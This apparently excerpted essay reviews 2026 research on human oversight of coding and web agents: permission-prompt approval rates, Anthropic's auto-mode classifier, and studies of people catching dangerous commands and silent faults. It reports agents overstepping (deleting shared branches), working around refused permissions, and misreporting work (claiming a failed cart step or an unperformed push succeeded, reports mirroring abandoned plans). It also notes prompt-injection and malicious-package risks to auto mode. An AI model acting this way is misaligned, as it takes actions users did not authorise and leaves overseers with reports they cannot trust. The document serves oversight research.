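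People may also be less involved in harder work. In software that businesses had connected to Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. These figures are Claude's estimates, which tend to overstate human involvement, and they compare different customers' systems. Still, approving every step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps, so people may be least involved in the tasks where watching could teach them the most.

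### What an approval rate of 97% means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of permission prompts. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove fatigue. If only one prompt in 200 should be refused, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.5% of them. A user who approved everything without looking would miss every bad request, but their 100% approval rate would be almost impossible to tell apart from the careful user's.

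By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers these almost equivalent, because a script can do nearly anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped nearly all permission checks. Many people had evidently decided that the prompts were not worth answering. That may be sensible for a project they can easily restore, but it is riskier on a computer that holds company passwords.

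Users reject plans much more often than permission prompts. Claude Code can present a plan for a task before changing anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic thinks this is because people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and concerns something the user cares about, while a permission prompt may be one of dozens that afternoon and concern a command the user only half understands.

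The two rates measure different things, though. Rejecting a plan is often part of discussing it, because the user can tell Claude what to change and get another version. A programmer might reject a safe plan for being too elaborate. Users who receive plans may also have chosen to review the agent's approach. The 39% rate shows that people will push back when a decision interests them, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

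People who read an agent's proposal may still not judge it independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to work through a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code and recommend a policy. Four of the analytical decisions had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and the analysts did not know its preference was random. They chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated its arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

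Either answer was reasonable, so the analysts weren't making errors, and they may have found the arguments persuasive. But the agent had largely determined choices that many of them regarded as their own. If the engineer reviews and approves a plan in the evening, she may be less of a check on the agent than she believes.

### One dangerous command per tester

The approval rate doesn't show how many bad requests people catch. To find out, a research vendor hired by Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

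Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From Anthropic's figures for the disagreements between people and the check, the full comparison is:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
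| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a person as well as the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, so the human supervisor added very little, as with the better routine in the cockpit experiment. Testers refused only about 5% of the commands that got past the check, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which makes a person less useful as a backup.

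Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's attention declined. The difference looks like monitoring decay, and approval fatigue is a natural explanation.

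The overall catch rate can fall during a session even if each tester stays equally attentive. Suppose half the testers are careful and catch 30% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and catch 5%. Early on, the overall catch rate is 17.5%. But careful testers read slowly and may finish with fewer than 50 prompts, so the people who see a dangerous command after the fiftieth prompt could all be hasty. The overall rate would then fall to 5%.

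The comparison would be good evidence of an average decline if the researchers chose the position of the dangerous command at random and everyone worked long enough to reach it. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how they chose the position, or how many testers got beyond 50 prompts. Even with a random position, the comparison wouldn't show whether everyone became a little less careful or a few people stopped reading altogether. Distinguishing the two would take several dangerous commands per person, though anyone who caught the first would probably look harder for the next.

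Even early in the session, before the share of testers who caught the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5%, roughly five in six approved it. Fatigue from that session's prompts cannot explain most of those early misses. The testers may have already had a habit of approving commands, failed to understand this one, or judged that it could do no harm there.

They had some reason to think so. Nobody's own code or customers were at risk, so a tester who wanted to finish the job had little to lose by approving. An engineer who might delete her team's database has a stronger motive to read the prompt. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have made it easier to catch. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that users catch in their own work, and the true figure could be higher or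 lower.

The company also had an interest in the result. Its post announced that auto mode would become the default and presented the experiment as a reason. A low human catch rate strengthened the case for removing the prompts, and so did a finding that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss despite that interest. But the result depends on details such as how the testers earned their pay and what the commands looked like, and a company with no product to promote might have chosen them differently.

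### What the automated check covers

In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check by the second model. The second model checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands and anything that sends data elsewhere. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

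Auto mode is mainly meant to stop the agent from going beyond what the user wanted. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of development in a project). The agent began deleting branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

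The check did less well on real cases like this than its 89% score suggests. In the March evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped during real work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

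The August post argues that few people review so carefully, and supports this with records of real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These sessions were less artificial than the experiment, but people chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode, so flagging more of them in auto mode would lower its percentage.

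In a blog post about the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that, in one evaluation, auto mode resisted every attempt to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in outside material. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent installs because a project's own instructions say to.

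Auto mode's check could stop the agent from destroying the engineer's database overnight, but the main gap for her is that it doesn't catch ordinary bugs. If her agent converts a time zone incorrectly while editing a project file, auto mode allows the edit without sending it to the second model. Permission prompts never gave her much protection from such bugs either, because a request to edit the right file looks normal whether or not the edit is correct. She has to read or test the code to find them.

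### What developers say about permission prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who are outside Anthropic, asked developers how they handle these requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 people who use coding agents, 12 of whom used Claude Code. They then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the real share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit such a change. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

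These answers make the experiment's low catch rate more believable, but they suggest that it may understate how careful people are when more is at stake. About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in an isolated environment, much like the one the testers had. Time pressure may also make people less careful. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided not to read any of it and only to test whether it worked.

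The survey partly supports Anthropic's account of active monitoring. Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. But 40.2% said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% said they pay less attention once it has performed reliably several times. People could choose more than one answer, and many probably do all of these things on different days. Someone who watches a difficult task closely may ignore a routine one, so a high rate of interruptions doesn't show that a person is attentive whenever it matters.

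The interviewees stepped back after several good runs, as the engineer did after fifty, and they did not describe calculating how many successes they needed before they relaxed.

Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers, partly through their own contacts and social media, and the volunteers' answers describe what they believe they do. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to take part. The study shows the range of developers' habits better than it measures how common each one is.

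Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan (2026) in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules beforehand. Those who wrote rules blocked fewer of the actions in which the agent overstepped than either other group. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the day, and people then explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions. They recognized that these decisions needed their judgment, but lacked the knowledge or attention to make them well.

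Refusing an action may not prevent it either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which eventually stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Watching this happen would teach a user something valuable about how the agent responds to limits, but a user who saw only the finished work would probably never know that the issue had come up.

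### Starting without the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By late September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the change, the default applied more widely. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new versions now start in auto mode on every plan when people use the agent in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Existing users keep any other default they have set, and some organisations that handle medical data still start with manual approval. Everyone else has to opt into approval prompts, and new users see one notice about auto mode before the agent starts work.

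Many new users therefore no longer follow the pattern behind February's rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40%. Part of that pattern always came from the settings, because Anthropic had switched on the prompts that people started with. An engineer who joined the same firm in September could reach her fiftieth run without approving a single routine command.

How much she loses depends on what users learned from the prompts. If most people approved them without reading, she has missed little and avoided a bad habit. She can still watch the agent's commands appear on her screen, and she can pay more attention to them if she doesn't have to keep clicking. But nothing now requires her to look. A prompt stopped the agent until the user responded, and a conscientious beginner could use the pause to find out what a command did.

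She will also get fewer questions from the agent. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions show a beginner where a task could be done in more than one way, much as the critical states in Huang and colleagues' experiment showed people which moments mattered. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions call for it.

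In return, she gets some information the old system did not provide. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code notifies her and adds the action to a list she can open. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action. At that rate, someone with ten sessions a week would get about one labelled example a week of the agent attempting something it probably should not. The Berlin experiments suggest that a few such examples could make her more vigilant, but mainly about similar failures. A list of blocked commands contains no examples of misreported tests or faulty code.

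If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The newcomer's first permission prompt may therefore come after the check has blocked several of the agent's actions as dangerous. She might read it carefully because it is unusual, or approve it because she has never had to judge one before. Anthropic could investigate by comparing how people who joined shortly before and shortly after 14 August respond to the same kinds of requests months later.

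Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. A newcomer who follows this advice may be reviewing commands one by one for the first time when a mistake would do the most damage.

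## A coding experiment with hidden faults and short-lived alertness

Even a user who judges every permission prompt correctly may accept faulty code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people find such faults in work a coding agent has just finished. Participants had the code in front of them and no other task, so the experiment mainly shows whether people recognise a fault in a run they have already opened. It also hints at how long a warning keeps them alert. It does not show whether they would open the run at all, or remember anything weeks later.

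### Finding a missing refund

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One said they checked an AI's work at first, then left it alone once it was "doing a good job". Another began checking more after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". The interviews could not show how long this alertness lasts, so the researchers designed their experiment partly to find out.

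Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short tasks with an agent that edited their file directly. Before submitting each task, they had to run a set of automatic checks and pass them. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and change the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent.

The researchers controlled the code the agent produced in each of six tasks. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a visible failure, which made the checks fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two it had a silent failure, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. Each of the two rounds included one task of each kind, and participants saw how their first three solutions had actually done before starting the second round.

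One task was to work out each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. In the silent version, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Some invented amounts show why this was easy to miss:

| What the participant enters | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| A charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 |
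| A charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The second test is sensible, since the code has to handle cancellations, but the code passes it. To catch the fault by testing, a participant had to think of refunds, enter one, know the correct total and notice that the code gave a different one. They then had to correct the code and test it again. A participant could also find the fault by reading the code closely.

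Nine of the 12 people who faced this fault fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a fault in a timetable task, where the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and so merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. Across all six tasks, people fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. This is close to the 40% used in the engineer's worked example for s, the chance that opening a faulty run reveals its fault. But the average combines rates as different as 8% and 75%, so it is a poor estimate for any particular fault. If her agent's mistakes mostly resembled the timetable one, she could open every run and still miss nearly all of them.

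### Checking without finding anything

Few participants simply trusted the automatic checks. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent fault, they did something more, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
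| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Most of the failures happened before participants had any evidence to interpret, when they checked the code without asking what in particular might be wrong with it. A mental model of the agent could help here by suggesting what to test, but the participants were new to this agent, and its faults followed no pattern they could have learned.

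Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had caught a silent fault, as they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed one. Time was more informative, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed, though finding the fault may have made them feel thorough. Still, the engineer would probably learn more by asking whether she had checked a run as carefully as she usually does than by asking whether she felt sure of it.

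Participants fixed 27.8% of silent faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks in the second round, but they were more likely to recognise a fault when an attempt produced evidence of it. They did so in 11 of 15 such attempts in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

Seeing their results may have caused the improvement. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, learned that one had failed, and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks may also have helped, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects because every participant saw their results. Unlike the engineer with her overnight runs, these participants were told which of their accepted solutions were wrong. They still missed nearly half of the faults in the second round, and their average confidence fell only from 4.17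 to 4.09.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

The researchers expected a visible failure to make people check the following task more carefully. Overall, it made almost no difference. Participants fixed 38.9% of silent faults that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. The researchers then divided the later cases by what had happened in between:

| Position of the silent fault | Fixed | People |
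|---|---|---|
| Directly after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) | 12 |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 6 |

If we take the result at face value, a single success was enough to undo the effect of the warning. Users whose agents usually succeed would then be off guard when most failures occurred.

The comparison uses very few cases, however. With 11 tasks in the smaller group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. The published numbers are also inconsistent by one case, since the two groups contain 13 fixed faults in 35 tasks while the overall figure of 40% implies 14. If the extra fix belonged to the smaller group, making it 2 of 11, a standard test would give about a 14% chance of a gap this large arising by luck, which most researchers would not count as a finding.

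The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, and some tasks were much harder than others. The difference in the groups' results remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but they had to estimate each task's difficulty from about a dozen people.

Fading alertness alone also doesn't explain the fall to 9%. If the warning had worn off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39% of faults, as they did before the visible failure. A failure followed by a success may have left them less careful than they were at the start, but chance or harder tasks seem at least as likely. *Looks Fine to Me* treats the result as suggestive.

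The effect lasted longer in the Berlin experiments, where one early failure kept people's checking high for two hours, but a red light showed them when to check. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planned work with a language model and had no such signal. Their trust was higher during the task than before it, and they checked intermediate results less in the second half of the session. They were also hurrying to finish by then, so rising trust may not have been why they checked less.

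Records from software projects cover a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) over seven months. They approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, when they also wrote about a fifth fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

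Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust does, because reviewers with good reason to approve more could still have inspected the code just as closely. But reviewers often comment because something needs changing, so better code would also produce fewer comments. Developers updated all four main agents during the period, and the study did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Its finding that experienced reviewers approve more therefore doesn't show that they miss more faults.

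### Skill at the task and experience with agents

Programming skill helped people fix silent faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the 6 participants who called themselves beginners fixed 16.7% of them, while the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1% and the 7 advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The null result counts against the idea that people learn to oversee agents by using them. People who often give agents long tasks have had many chances to see one fail, and if those chances had taught them where to look, they should have done better than newcomers. The evidence is weak, though, because thirty-six people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers did not separate participants who had watched their agents work from those who had only collected the results.

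Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found that even expertise in the task offers limited protection. They observed 20 professionals at a technology company thinking aloud as they spent 30 minutes using a coding agent on a test the company had used to hire data scientists. The task was to predict which employees would leave, and the instructions stated that the data did not record who had left.

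Left to itself, the agent tended to invent the missing record from the same information it then used for its predictions. For instance, it might label everyone with few meetings as a leaver, then predict who left from their number of meetings. A model built this way can look more than 90% accurate because it only recovers the rule used to create the labels. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 produced one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it. The 11 included 4 of the 6 experts who had built a model and 7 of the 9 less experienced people.

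Experts understood their work better on average, scoring 51% on questions about what they had produced, compared with 22% for the others. But three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent, and one handed it to several agents at once and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Ma and colleagues measured trust before the session and found that it correlated with participants' confidence in the finished work but not with the work's quality. The sample was small and participants rated their own expertise, but the result is consistent with the Python tasks, where people who missed silent faults were also highly confident.

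Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a far larger sample, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Novices' sessions ended in what the company calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate or more expert users. A background in software mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

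The refund example shows why knowledge of the subject might be more useful than knowledge of programming. An accountant who has never written Python knows that a full refund should leave nothing owing. Spotting the timetable fault probably requires both, since a person has to realise that back-to-back classes don't clash and suspect that the code treats them as if they did.

However, verified success is a poor measure of oversight. A session counts as one only if Claude judges that the user achieved their aim and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. The silent faults in the Python experiment passed their tests, so a session in which the user missed one could easily count as a verified success. Claude also based its ratings of expertise partly on what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from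 how expertise was measured. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that people who know their subject get more done with an agent, but they don't show how many faults those people accept.

### Whether using agents wears away the skill to oversee them

If skill at the task matters more than time spent with agents, the engineer has reason to worry that five weeks of delegation, and then years of it, may weaken her own programming. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their case applies Bainbridge's argument about unused skills to agents. They add that an agent produces more material than anyone can follow, so users fall back on shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

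Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they offer no measurements of it. Tired users tend to approve confident reports that are easy to skim. If developers train later models on those approvals, the resulting agents could write more such reports and be harder to oversee.

They wrote a position paper, and the evidence it draws on supports some parts of the argument better than others. The claim that people understand less of the work they delegate has good experimental support. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had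 to extend their program using only the chatbot, the agent's users lost most of their lead, despite starting from better code.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it.

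These experiments are much more relevant to the colleague who learns programming mainly by delegating, and who may never acquire the skill to find a fault, than to the engineer, who already has it. A person can fail to remember one program written by an agent without becoming a worse programmer.

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from medicine. After several centres introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the research, treats this as early, contested evidence. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. An earlier randomised trial had also found no benefit from the same kind of assistance, which makes it harder to explain why doctors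 would come to depend on it. For software, the review found only industry usage data and people's own reports. It is therefore plausible but not demonstrated that programmers become worse at finding faults after long use of agents.

Much of this research also compares people who use AI with people who don't, so it measures the effect of delegating work, not of overseeing it. Someone could review an agent's code and still regularly write her own. In the Python experiment, participants got better at finding faults between the first and second rounds, so overseeing an agent doesn't always weaken that skill, at least over a single session with feedback.

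Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while following a many-step plan. This difference suggests that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to do so.

Two of their proposed remedies make sense even if the decline turns out to be small. One is for people to do their ordinary work without AI at regular intervals. The other is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Planted errors would let the engineer learn which faults she had accepted, as participants did between rounds. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could also use such tests to monitor staff.

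### The missing test of transfer

No published experiment appears to have had people watch an agent live and then tested them on runs they did not see. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were at their desks throughout and reviewed each piece of code as soon as the agent finished it, so they never moved from live oversight to overseeing runs they had not watched.

The closest studies each cover part of the problem. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studied how people revise their beliefs about an AI and when they hand it a decision, using three tasks with the AI's accuracy fixed on each. This bears on how reliable the engineer might judge the agent to be after her five weeks, but not on her ability to find a fault. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a developer often has to both check an agent's code and approve its actions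 during a single task, but that researchers know little about whether people who are careful at one are careful at the other.

Many users may also have had little chance to learn by watching agents work live. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers rarely monitored their agents in real time. They tended to delegate small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so they glanced at the screen or waited for the result.

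A direct test would randomly assign people to watch an agent work, see only its finished results, or do the same tasks by hand. Some weeks later, all of them would receive the same finished runs, a few with silent faults, while they had other work to do. If people who had seen only results caught 40% of the faults and those who had watched live caught 55%, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes each person judges one faulty run. Giving everyone several would reduce the number of people needed.

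## Reviewing finished runs from summaries and logs

People in the Python experiment could see the faulty code, but an engineer reviewing an overnight run starts with the agent's account of what it did and must decide whether to look further. Several studies from 2026 examined how well people can judge a finished run from summaries and traces. They mainly test whether the material contains a sign of the fault and whether people read it correctly. They show how hard it is to review a finished run, but not whether watching an agent live prepares people to do it.

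### Three errands for a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. Magentic-UI's ordinary trace contains the plan, a description of each action, short summaries and regular screenshots.

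In the first study, people ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to leave a run and come back to it. They could also edit the agent's plan or take over the browser.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | An item the participant had added to the order was missing |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll to the appetiser section |
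| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent guessed the child's ticket price |

These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the figures are not typical failure rates.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Nothing in the log looked wrong, because all three items belonged in the order and the agent described the failed step as if it had worked. The participant would have seen the problem by looking at the cart.

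The aquarium task was harder to check. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

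The second person's case is a small example of what live watching can catch, but it took luck, and the agent still failed to find the resident price. The researchers counted the assumption as an error only if the participant had specified otherwise, so the score of 10 failures in 12 was generous.

### Why a sensible process reassures people

The second study was closer to what the engineer does in the mornings. Participants imagined that they had returned to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study.

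The study used three kinds of summary. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation design was a written answer with phrases linked to screenshots. The Specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants could always open the full trace as well.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time on a wrong answer |
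|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

People judged wrong answers least accurately with the Flowchart, the design that stayed closest to the agent's process. But the percentages for wrong answers represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the Flowchart's may just have been harder.

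People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Six people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the process looked "quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one.

The trouble is that an agent can take sensible steps and still get the wrong result. Suppose the engineer's agent fails in 4% of runs, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the good runs and 90% of the faulty ones. After she sees a reasonable process, the chance of a fault is:

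(0.04 × 0.90) / (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 3.8%

She has learned almost nothing, though she may feel much more confident. Her five weeks of watching could even make the problem worse. She now knows what a normal run looks like, so a normal-looking trace will reassure her, even if a step has failed without changing the rest of the run.

Still, a reviewer can't ignore the process. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never opened a review it needed to read. Participants also found the Specification confusing without the surrounding steps, and turned to the full trace more often with it than with the other designs. A description of the process can help people notice a missing step but is much less useful for finding a step the agent attempted and got wrong.

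### A faster review that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the Specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. They had about five minutes per task and could search the web. Half of the answers they judged were wrong.

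Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, people who recognised a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation, and g is −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means they took less time.

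| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken by people who recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. People using the ordinary trace also rejected two right answers, and nobody using the new interface did.

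With so few participants, these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. The checklist could explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand and followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly judged to be met still got a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

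Across all answers, the new interface saved an average of 12 seconds out of 233. At that rate, the engineer could open about 26 runs in the time she now needs for 25. If the ticks also persuaded her to trust a faulty run, she would have saved very little time in return for that risk.

### What agents' own reports leave out

The engineer's agent writes its reports without a researcher to prepare them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the average report referred to about one action in eleven. They also tested how much of a run a reader could reconstruct from the report alone, by giving each report to a language model and asking it to list the types of action the report implied. The model scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log. A programmer might do better by filling gaps with actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, which the researchers told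 the model not to do.

About a third of the claims in the reports were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. To check a claim like this, a reader has to find the action that verified the outcome, and there may not be one. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contained no command to do so.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined whether reports describe the plan or what the agent did instead. On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. The researchers reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running. They then counted how many steps of the report (R) appeared in the same order in the plan (P) and in the log (L), and divided each count by the length of the report. The difference shows which one the report resembles more:

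Repair = (steps R shares with P − steps R shares with L) / steps in R

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads the file, changes it and reads it again, but reports that it read the file, changed it and ran the tests. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the score is (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

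The median score was zero, but scores rose sharply as agents departed further from their plans. This is worrying for anyone who approves a plan and reads a report after the run, because the report may resemble the plan most closely when the agent has abandoned it.

Part of the pattern follows from how the score works, though. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the entire plan, so the report can't resemble the plan more than it resembles the log. The researchers also classified plans and reports by their wording but logs by the tools the agent used. If they misclassified the same phrase in the plan and the report, the agent would seem to have departed from its plan and the report would seem to follow the plan. The drift towards the plan may be real, but the scores probably make it look stronger than it is.

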